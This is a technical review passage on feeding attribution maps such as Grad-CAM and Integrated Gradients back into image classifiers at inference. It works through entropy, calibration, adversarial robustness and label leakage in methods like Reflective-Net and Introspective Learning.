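# Feeding explanations back into neural networks at inference to reduce uncertainty and improve robustness

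## What does it mean to feed an explanation back into a model?

An attribution map is a set of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to a chosen output of a neural network. The parts are pixels or regions in a photograph and words in a text. Researchers developed these maps mainly to let people inspect a model's decisions. A doctor, for example, could see which area of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. In explanation feedback, software computes the map while the model is running, then uses it to change how the model processes the same input. The aim is a better second answer, though an answer can improve in one respect and not in another.

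*Inferential Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2025), describes an ordinary image classifier as a feed-forward system, in which the input passes through the layers once and the scores at the last layer determine the answer. Gradients measure how the output would change if something earlier in the network changed. They are computed from the output back toward the input, and the forward pass does not use them. Feedback methods try to use them, but what gradients can add is limited because they come from the same weights and input as the first answer.

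### Computing an attribution map

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formally define an attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their definition uses a network $F$ that maps an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ to a number between 0 and 1, and a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$ relative to that baseline. The definition does not specify how to compute these numbers, and methods differ a good deal.

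The simplest method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the weight on each pixel is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score $S_c$ for class $c$:

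$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Here $k$ runs over the colour channels, so each pixel gets the largest gradient magnitude among its red, green and blue values. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

What this measures is sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a one-variable case: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

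$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, which is manageable for a researcher studying one image but a lot for a system that must explain every input it receives.

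An attribution map can satisfy completeness and still be unsafe to act on. Another of their examples is the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, whereas the Shapley-Shubik method, borrowed from the economics of cost sharing, gives each variable one half. A feedback system that used Integrated Gradients and erased every input with a zero score would reset $x_2$ to 0, and the output would fall from 1 to 0. Theory has not settled the choice between methods either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later authors found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and they prove new uniqueness results from different sets of axioms.

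Grad-CAM, the method behind many feedback experiments on images, works inside the network. A convolutional layer produces feature maps, grids that record how strongly each learned filter responds at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of a feature map $A^k$ to get one weight for that map. They then sum the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

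$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A case small enough to do by hand has two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.25:

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 0.25\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

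If the class is "cat", the upper left of the image might contain a cat's ear and the lower right a dog's muzzle, which counts against "cat". The finished heatmap gives the muzzle the same value as empty background because the method sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because without it the maps sometimes covered more than the class in question and located objects less well. But if a feedback system erases the zero cells, it also erases the evidence against its first answer.

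The Grad-CAM heatmap is coarse. In the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. But the heatmap is specific to a class, whereas the paper found that pixel-level gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same picture look nearly identical. Computing it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Both input gradients and Grad-CAM remain standard teaching material, as in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

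### The loop

Feedback at inference, meaning while a trained model is in use, has four steps.

1. Predict. The network processes the input and produces class probabilities. This is the first pass.
2. Explain. Software picks an output, usually the top-scoring class, and computes its attribution map.
3. Act. The system uses the map to alter the input, the network's internal processing or whatever comes after it.
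4. Predict again. The second pass produces the final answer.

The choice of output in the second step matters because nobody supplies the correct label in deployment, so the map explains the class that the network predicted, right or wrong. Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems*, tested maps that explain the correct class instead. They kept only the pixels with a positive Integrated Gradients score for that class, set the rest to zero, and fine-tuned the classifier on the masked images. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 97.6% on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and from 85.7% to 90.9% on CIFAR10, a similar set of smaller images. They call the assumption unrealistic for new inputs. A mask computed from the right answer can carry that answer into the second pass, so these gains are at best an upper limit on what a working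 loop could achieve.

The action in the third step can take several forms. The most direct is to mask or crop the input to keep the high-scoring regions, or to remove them if an intruding object seems to be driving the prediction. But masked images look unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that when a test deletes pixels to check a map, the score may change simply because the picture has become unnatural. The same can happen when the model makes a second prediction on a masked image.

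A gentler option is to leave the input unchanged and reweight features inside the network. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) describes a map $M(x)$ of the regions responsible for uncertainty and multiplies inputs or features by $1 - M(x)$. Used alone, this gives high weight to unimportant background, and the full method retrains the model on the masked features. A second classifier can also take the map as input and learn from examples how to use it. Apicella and colleagues built a related system, in which a small "mixer" network takes the image and map as input and produces a soft mask for a classifier whose weights stay fixed.

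In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the natural place to intervene is attention, the set of weights that governs how much each word or image region influences the rest of the computation. A system can raise those weights on high-scoring parts, or adjust decoding, the rule that selects the next word. It can also withhold the answer and pass the case to a person. This last option stops the loop after the third step, so the map serves only as a warning and doesn't affect the prediction.

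### What counts as an improvement

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Prabhushankar and AlRegib illustrate the effect of noise with a four-class example where the top two probabilities change from 89% and 9% to 53% and 39%. If the other two classes split the remainder equally, entropy rises from about 0.41 to 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.39 (using natural logarithms).

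Entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to identify. A common way to separate them is to collect predictions from several plausible models. The average of the models' individual entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and subtracting it from the entropy of their averaged prediction estimates the epistemic part. If two models each give 50–50 for "cat" and "dog", all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the averaged prediction is still 50–50, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A single set of probabilities from one network is not enough to distinguish these cases.

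Calibration error compares confidence with results. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\big|$$

A model that claims 90% confidence on a hundred images and gets 70 right has an error of 0.20.

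Suppose a two-class model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its entropy is 0.50. A feedback step that erases whatever did not support the first answer might push confidence to 95% without changing any answer. Entropy then falls to 0.20, but accuracy stays at 80% and calibration error rises to 0.15. Conversely, dividing an overconfident model's raw scores by a constant above one raises entropy and can improve calibration, while the ranking of classes, and hence accuracy, stays the same. Good calibration is not enough either, since a model that gives every case the average frequency of each class is well calibrated but nearly useless. Lower entropy therefore shows only that the model became more confident, and accuracy and calibration error are also needed to judge whether that confidence is justified.

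Robustness also needs splitting. Corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs altered by noise, blur, weather or similar changes that nobody chose in order to fool the model. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered on purpose, within a stated limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$. The attacker looks for the change that maximises the model's loss $\ell$, a measure of its error on the true label $y$:

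$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

Testers cannot try every $\delta$, so they search for ones that cause errors. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and pulls the result back inside the limit. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against all allowed $\delta$, because a better search may find errors that a weaker one missed.

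This is why a defence needs adaptive evaluation, which tests it against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the attack accordingly. For a feedback loop, the attack has to target the first pass, map, action and second pass together, because an attack computed on the classifier alone doesn't test the full system. Even an attack on the full loop can fail without showing that the defence is robust. For example, a hard mask, which keeps or deletes each pixel outright, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by replacing the mask with a smooth approximation or by searching without gradients, and may also try to move the map off the object.

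### Feedback in use and explanations in training

Most work that uses explanations to improve models does so during training, when labels are available and the benefit ends up in the weights. In the division that *IMPACTX* (2025) adopts, explanations can enter training through the data, the intermediate features, the loss or the gradient update. A typical loss term, given in *From Attribution to Action* (2025), is $d(\Phi_y(x), M(x))$, the distance between the model's map $\Phi_y(x)$ for class $y$ and a mask $M(x)$ marking where the map should lie. *Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed such techniques and found real benefits, with success depending on the model, the dataset and the explanation method. A method belongs to training, rather than to feedback at inference, if deleting its attribution code after training leaves every answer unchanged.

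*CHALLENGER* (Tomani and Cremers, 2022) passes that test. It computes maps with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. In each training batch, it lowers the highest- or lowest-scoring features by a fixed amount in a quarter of the examples, raises them in another quarter, and leaves the remaining half unchanged. The network has to learn to classify despite these changes. On a version of the MNIST digit set cut to 30 training images, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 71.1% and calibration error fell from 0.454 to 0.242. Altering randomly chosen features instead gave little or no gain, which is good evidence that the maps contributed to the improvement.

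The gains shrink with more data, to about one percentage point of accuracy on full CIFAR10. On heart recordings, where the comparison model already had standard safeguards against overfitting, the gain was under one point, about the size of the reported 95% confidence intervals. On the Reuters news dataset, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.4%, but calibration did not improve, with calibration error going from 0.115 to 0.117.

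In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend against attacks by training on images altered by PGD and adding penalties when the Grad-CAM map shifts under attack or differs from a reference mask. The mask is a greyscale copy of the image, used as a rough stand-in for the object's location. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy on the LabelMe photographs was 55.7%, against 4.2% for ordinary training, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher. The main comparison doesn't include a network trained with PGD alone, so we can't tell from it how much the explanations contributed, although Chen and colleagues report that removing any one of the added terms hurts either robustness or the quality of the maps. The deployed system is an ordinary one-pass classifier, so a PGD attack on the classifier targets the entire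 system.

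## What can a model learn from its own explanation?

Because software computes an attribution map from the input and the model's weights, the map holds no information about the true label that these lack. Information theory states this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the true label and $t$ any fixed procedure, such as running a trained network and computing a map. Then

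$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning the other. Supplying the map alongside the input gains nothing either, since $I(X, t(X);Y) = I(X;Y)$.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a matching result for decisions. The ideal agent in the proof knows how inputs, predictions and explanations relate to the truth, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. An explanation computed from the features and the prediction doesn't raise that payoff. Even the prediction is redundant if the agent has the model's full input.

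But these results concern an ideal reader of the input, and trained networks usually fall short of that. If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog, no map will help. If the evidence is there and the network used it badly, a second pass might use it better. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use:

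$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach, with or without the input. (Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label.) Unlike mutual information, $\mathcal{V}$-information can grow through computation. The paper's example is an encrypted message. Encryption destroys no information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the text, but an ordinary text classifier can use only the decrypted version.

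The same thing can happen with an attribution map. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is whether their signs match. A logistic regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets no usable information, because neither input correlates with the label. A network that computes $x_1x_2$ is always right, and multiplying each input by its gradient gives the map $(x_1x_2,\, x_1x_2)$. A logistic regression on that map also classifies perfectly, so usable information rises from 0 bits to 1. But each entry of the map equals the network's original output. An experiment on feedback therefore has to compare the network's answer after feedback with its first answer, because beating a weaker model on the raw input proves little.

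### Where a gain could come from

Extra computation can help when good answers are hard to find but easy to check. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make this argument for text generation in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Finding a language model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every prompt, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. They drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step. An image classifier with ten classes has no such search problem, because one forward pass gives the probability of every class. Extra computation would have to help the classifier in some other way, such as by correcting how the first pass weighted features.

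Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a more dramatic example of computation producing something useful. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, reached superhuman strength given the rules of its games but no human data. That took long training, whereas a feedback loop may add only one backward pass and one more forward pass.

A gain can also come from knowledge that the first network lacks. A second stage trained on labelled examples has such knowledge in its weights, and so does a model trained on other photographs to repaint parts of an image. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes an agent that has to predict from a quantity whose mean it doesn't know. Subtracting the mean makes the task easier, but whoever subtracts it must know it. Without any such knowledge, the loop has little information to use. Guo and colleagues point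 out that an agent with no information about how features or predictions relate to the truth has no grounds for judging an explanation.

An explanation could still help by masking misleading parts of the input. A masked image can't contain more information about the label than the original, so an ideal classifier would never need the mask. Masking helps only when the network would have used the removed part incorrectly.

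### How a mask can confirm the first answer

Suppose a two-class model adds up the contributions of four image regions and converts the total $s$ into a probability with $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For the predicted class, the contributions are

$$2.0 + 0.5 - 1.0 - 1.2 = 0.3$$

which gives a probability of 0.57 and an entropy of 0.68 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now let a feedback step drop every region that counted against the prediction. The total becomes 2.5, the probability 0.92 and the entropy 0.27. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the prediction was right.

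The result is the same for any input to this kind of model. The total is $P - N$, where $P$ is the support for the predicted class and $N$ is the evidence against it. Since the model predicted that class, $P > N$, and dropping the negative terms leaves $P$. Confidence can only rise and the answer never changes, so accuracy can't improve on any dataset.

The second pass also worsens calibration. If 57% of predictions like this one are correct, raising their confidence to 92% increases average log loss from 0.68 to 1.14. Deleting two of the four regions at random also lowers the entropy, to an average of 0.52 across the six possible pairs, because fewer opposing terms remain to cancel each other. A fall in entropy after masking is therefore weak evidence that the map highlights anything important.

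In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove more generally that a map computed for the predicted class can select features that make this class look more probable than it is given the whole input. They also prove that such a map can't, on average, let an ideal predictor give the true label a higher log-likelihood than the full input would. A map computed for the true class can, by leaking the answer. The correct-class masks of Apicella and colleagues carry this risk. Jethani and colleagues illustrate the leak with a hospital note containing "pt denies chest pain". If an explanation omits "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may appear to have an 80% chance.

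Their remedy is to choose features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to those from the full input. If only two of the model's four regions could be kept, this rule would pick +2.0 and −1.2, which give a probability of 0.69, much closer to the original 0.57 than 0.92 is. The remedy makes sense in theory, but its advantage in tests on clinical data was uneven. Jethani and colleagues revealed a growing share of the top-scoring features to a separate model and averaged the log-likelihood of the true label (higher is better). On retinal images, the best method of the new kind scored −1.40, against −1.44 for Integrated Gradients and −1.99 for Grad-CAM. On hospital discharge summaries, the best of the usual methods scored −0.614, slightly ahead of the new kind's −0.618.

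Test-time adaptation offers evidence of what happens when real networks are optimised directly for confidence. One common form updates some of the weights during use to lower predictive entropy, without using an attribution map. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this assumes confident predictions are usually correct. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that entropy minimisation raised confidence at every level of image corruption, with larger increases as the corruption got worse. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, only weakly predicted whether it answered questions about real-world photographs correctly.

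*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) is evidence on the other side. It used a language model's own confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning and reported better reasoning. This can work if more confident answers tend to be better and the procedure can change which answer the model gives. The mask in the four-region example cannot change the model's answer, so it does not meet the second condition.

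### Keep or remove?

So far the mask has kept the evidence for the prediction, but sometimes it should remove that evidence. Suppose an attacker places a patch in a photograph given to a two-class model, and the contributions to the true class are +1.5 from the object, +0.2 from the background and −4 from the patch. The total is −2.3, so the true class gets a probability of 0.09 and the model predicts the other class. The map for that wrong prediction has the same numbers with their signs reversed, so the patch is the strongest evidence for it. Removing the patch raises the probability of the true class to 0.85.

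On the same photograph without the patch, the prediction is right and its strongest support is the object. Removing that leaves only the background.

| Action on the region that most supports the prediction | True-class probability, image with patch | True-class probability, clean image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Remove it | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Keep only this region | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Neither rule is safe for both images, and the map alone isn't enough to choose between them. In both cases it marks one region as the main reason for the prediction, but it doesn't show whether that reason is legitimate.

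A threshold of 3 would remove the patch, which contributes 4, and keep the object, which contributes 1.5. But someone has to set the threshold using other images, which is outside knowledge, and an attacker who learns its value can make a patch that contributes 2.9. That patch stays in, and the true class gets a probability of 0.23.

Always removing the strongest support raises the average probability of the true class here only when more than about 28% of images contain a patch. A single image's map doesn't show how common patches are, so a system that removes patches in practice needs further evidence that one is present, such as a detector or a check on how the prediction changes after removal.

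### Asking about every class

A map for the predicted class answers the question "why this class?" It can give a high score to evidence that supports several classes equally. Suppose a model chooses between cat, dog and truck, and two regions of an image make these contributions to the logits, the raw class scores:

| Region | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ears | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
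| Total | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0 |

The model predicts cat with a probability of 0.53, against 0.43 for dog. In the ordinary map for cat, fur accounts for 80% of the score, yet keeping only the fur leaves cat and dog tied. A contrastive map shows why the model chose cat rather than dog by subtracting the dog column from the cat column, which gives 0 for the fur and 0.2 for the ears. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) showed how to produce such maps from gradients without changing the image.

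There is also a cheap way to compare a class with all the others at once. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms that taking the gradient of a class's probability $p_c$, in place of its logit $z_c$, gives a weighted contrast:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

If we replace the gradients with the contributions from the table, the bracket is 0.09 for the fur and 0.11 for the ears, so the ears now rank first.

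Asking the question for every alternative makes the explanation depend less on the first answer. Suppose the model first answers cat, but the image shows a dog. The ordinary map for cat covers only the wrong class. The contrasts of cat with dog and cat with truck also show how dog compares with truck. Subtracting the cat–dog contrast from the cat–truck contrast gives 2.0 for the fur and 0.3 for the ears. A second stage that reads the full set therefore gets the same comparisons whichever class came first. With only two classes, this adds nothing, because the map for the alternative is the original with its signs reversed.

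The full set still reflects the model's weights. If the network wrongly treats snow as evidence for "wolf", every comparison involving wolf inherits the mistake. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, where a trained second stage reads gradients for all classes, acknowledge that the second stage can strengthen the first network's biases. They write that these gradients "add new information" on unfamiliar images, but that can't be true in the sense of the data-processing inequality. They take the gradients at the last layer, where each logit is $z_j = w_j \cdot h$ for a feature vector $h$. For any loss $J$ computed from the logits,

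$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j}\, h$$

so every gradient is a rescaled copy of the same features, with a multiplier that depends only on the logits and the chosen comparison. Any improvement has to come from what the second stage learned to do with them.

### Repeating the loop

If one round of feedback helps, more rounds might help further, depending on the rule. In the four-region example, dropping the negative contributions leaves +2.0 and +0.5. The next map has no negative terms to drop, so the probability stays at 0.92 in every later round. This stability doesn't show that the answer is correct.

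A rule that amplifies the evidence doesn't settle so early. If each round multiplies the supporting contributions by 1.5 and leaves the opposing ones alone, the probability goes from 0.57 to 0.82, then 0.97, then 0.998. The model approaches certainty without any new evidence.

Repeatedly removing the strongest evidence for whichever class is ahead makes the prediction swing back and forth. The probability of the original class goes from 0.57 to 0.15, 0.38, 0.62 and finally 0.50, when no evidence remains. The predicted class changes twice, so the final prediction depends on when the loop stops.

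Real networks are harder to predict, because masking one region can change how the network responds to the rest. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, tested this on synthetic images of squares, circles and triangles, with networks trained to detect whether any triangle was present. They multiplied each image by its attribution map and ran the model again on the result. Accuracy fell for ordinary convolutional networks with Grad-CAM maps, and fell less for networks designed to build their predictions directly from the map. Training the latter to produce similar maps on both passes made the drop much smaller. They used the second pass to check whether the maps contained enough evidence for the prediction, not to improve it, but systems that predict again from a masked image could lose accuracy in the same way.

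## Does a second prediction stage that reads explanations do better?

A system can pass the explanation to a second stage trained on labelled examples, instead of running the same network again on a masked image. The second stage can learn when to rely on the explanation. But it also adds weights and training, either of which could raise accuracy even if the explanation contributed nothing.

### Reflective-Net

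Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Reflective-Net*, trained an ordinary convolutional classifier and computed a Grad-CAM explanation at a middle layer. They then gave the image and the explanation to a second network with almost the same architecture. The explanation passes through two added convolutional layers, and the result joins the second network's feature maps at the corresponding layer.

Their explanation keeps more detail than a heatmap. Instead of adding all the weighted feature maps into one grid, Schneider and Vlachos divide them into $d$ groups $G_1, \ldots, G_d$ and add up each group separately:

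$$R_i^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \in G_i} \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

With 256 feature maps and $d = 16$, the explanation has 16 grids that each sum 16 maps. The second network therefore receives information about which kinds of feature supported class $c$ at each location. It can't learn about a feature from the explanation if the first network didn't detect that feature. For example, if a filter for dog ears outputs zero everywhere, its map adds zero to the explanation of every class.

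During training, about half of the images are paired with an explanation for the true class, and the rest with an explanation for a randomly chosen class. At inference, the explanation is for the class the first network predicted. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the plain classifier. The network is a VGG, a simple stack of convolutional layers, and the test images are from CIFAR-10.

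| Explanations in training | Test: predicted class | Test: true class | Test: random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and random classes | +0.98 | +5.22 | −1.61 |
| True class only | −0.01 | +17.0 | −82.9 |
| Predicted class only | 0.00 | +17.1 | −82.7 |
| Random class only | −10.4 | −16.0 | −0.5 |
| Noise instead of explanations | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.78 |

Only the predicted-class column describes a deployable system. The largest gain there is 0.98 points, averaged over five networks with a standard deviation of 0.1. A ResNet, a network whose layers have shortcut connections, gained 0.37 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the VGG gained 2.16 points and the ResNet gained 1.61.

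A single-channel heatmap did worse. With it, the VGG gained 0.38 points on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet lost 1.27. The ResNet lost the same amount whichever class the heatmap explained, so it had probably learned to ignore the heatmap.

### How an explanation can give away the label

The true-class-only row shows what goes wrong when every training explanation explains the correct class. The gradient weights $\alpha_k^c$ differ from class to class, so an explanation's pattern reveals which class it explains. The second network can therefore identify the correct class from the explanation during training and ignore the image.

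The results fit this account closely. Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, so a gain of 17.0 points and a loss of 82.9 points are both possible only if the plain classifier scored between 82.9% and 83.0%. The second network must therefore have been right almost every time with true-class explanations and wrong almost every time with random ones. With explanations of the predicted class, it did no better than the first network, which is what would happen if it copied the first network's answer.

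Training only on explanations for the predicted class produces the same failure. The first network classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so the predicted class is nearly always the true one. Mixing in explanations for random classes forces the second network to compare the explanation with the image.

But the mixture doesn't remove the leak. The explained class is still correct for about half of the training images, and each of the other nine classes for about 5%. A network could learn to favour the explained class without using anything else in the explanation. Schneider and Vlachos interpret the 5.22-point gain as evidence that knowing the right reasons helps, but the leak alone would also raise accuracy when the explained class is the true one. The leak could also be why the second network's training accuracy rises faster in the early epochs.

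The noise row partly controls for network size. Those networks had the same added layers and still lost accuracy, so the layers alone didn't produce the gain, although the noise itself may have reduced accuracy. A better control would give the second network only the name of the explained class, chosen by the same rule. If this did as well as the full explanation, the gain would come from combining two networks' predictions. Schneider and Vlachos didn't report such a test.

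Extra training is another possible cause, because the standard second network starts from the first network's trained weights and continues training. With random starting weights, the CIFAR-10 gain was 0.66 points for the VGG, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 0.04 points for the ResNet. On CIFAR-100 most of the gain remained, at 2.04 points for the VGG and 1.38 for the ResNet. All of these results are for clean images.

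### Introspective learning

On corrupted images the first prediction is wrong more often, and an explanation of a wrong prediction covers the wrong class. Prabhushankar and AlRegib made this objection to Reflective-Net in *Introspective Learning* and proposed to give the second stage a signal for every class. They suppose in turn that each class $I$ is the correct label $y_I$ and compute the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the weights $W_L$ of the last layer:

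$$r_I = \nabla_{W_L} J(y_I, f(x)), \qquad I = 1, \ldots, N$$

These are parameter gradients. Each one measures how the loss for the supposed label would change with a particular weight in the last layer. Unlike the scores in an attribution map, they don't refer to locations in the image. Prabhushankar and AlRegib also draw Grad-CAM heatmaps for questions such as "why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo?", but the second stage doesn't receive them.

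Every such gradient rescales the same last-layer feature vector $h$, so only the multipliers differ between classes. Suppose there are three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $h = (2, 1)$. If the supposed label is the second class and $J$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the multipliers are the probabilities with 1 subtracted from the second:

$$0.7\,h = (1.4,\ 0.7), \qquad -0.8\,h = (-1.6,\ -0.8), \qquad 0.1\,h = (0.2,\ 0.1)$$

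Doing this for all $N$ classes takes $N$ backward passes. The shortcut uses one backward pass with a target of 1 for every class, which gives the sum of the separate gradients. In the example, the multipliers become 1.1, −0.4 and −0.7.

The proof that adding the gradients together loses no information relies on two assumptions. It replaces the exponentials in the loss with second-order Taylor approximations, and it assumes the network is trained so well that every logit except the predicted class's is negligible. The gradient for label $I$ then affects only the weights of class $I$ and of the predicted class, so the separate gradients barely overlap. A blurred photograph can give several classes sizeable logits, so the second assumption is weakest on the images the method is supposed to help with. In practice, adding the gradients together made little difference to accuracy on corrupted images,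 which averaged 71.57% over five runs with this shortcut and 71.43% without it.

The main experiments replaced cross-entropy with squared error, using a target $M$ equal to the average of the highest logits on the training images. If $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$, the part of the gradient for that class's weights is then

$$r_j \propto (z_j - M)\,h$$

For this loss, the method keeps the same part for each class whether it runs one backward pass or $N$, so the shortcut is exact. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the second stage's inputs are mostly products of pairs of features. No $r_j$ compares two classes directly, so "why this class rather than that one?" describes the signal only loosely.

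For a ResNet-18 with 64 last-layer features and ten classes, this gives 640 numbers. Prabhushankar and AlRegib scale them to lie between −1 and 1 and feed them to a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. They train this second stage on the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 training images.

### Results on corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. On these 950,000 images, the second stage raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.89% to 71.4%, close to the 71.8% of a plain ResNet-50, a much larger network. The second stage also raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 75.2%.

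The gains grew with severity and exceeded five points for seven of the 19 corruptions. They were small for changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. Prabhushankar and AlRegib suggest that the early layers have already discarded the low-level information needed to correct for these changes.

Averaged over all the corruptions, calibration error also fell, from 0.14 to 0.07 for ResNet-18 and from 0.16 to 0.10 for ResNet-101. ResNet-101 had the smallest relative improvement of the four networks tested.

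The second stage brought no gain on clean CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-18's accuracy went from 91.02% to 90.93%, and its average calibration error stayed at 0.04. Prabhushankar and AlRegib expected this, arguing that the gradients for alternative classes add little on familiar images. They also argue that noise has to disturb the relations among all $N$ classes to mislead the second stage. But every gradient depends on the same feature vector $h$, so a corruption that changes $h$ changes all the gradients together.

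They also added the second stage to systems that were already designed to handle corruption.

| First stage | Accuracy alone (%) | With second stage (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.89 | 71.40 | 3.51 |
| Denoising before classification | 65.02 | 68.86 | 3.84 |
| Training on adversarial images | 68.02 | 70.86 | 2.84 |
| SimCLR | 70.28 | 73.32 | 3.04 |
| Training on corrupted images | 76.86 | 77.98 | 1.12 |
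| AugMix | 89.85 | 89.89 | 0.04 |

SimCLR learns features without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, and AugMix trains on mixtures of several altered versions of each image. AugMix, which here used a larger type of network, is by far the best first stage in the table. Adding the second stage to it barely improved accuracy but reduced calibration error by 43%. Someone who can choose how to train the classifier would gain far more accuracy from AugMix than from the second stage.

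### Where it did worse

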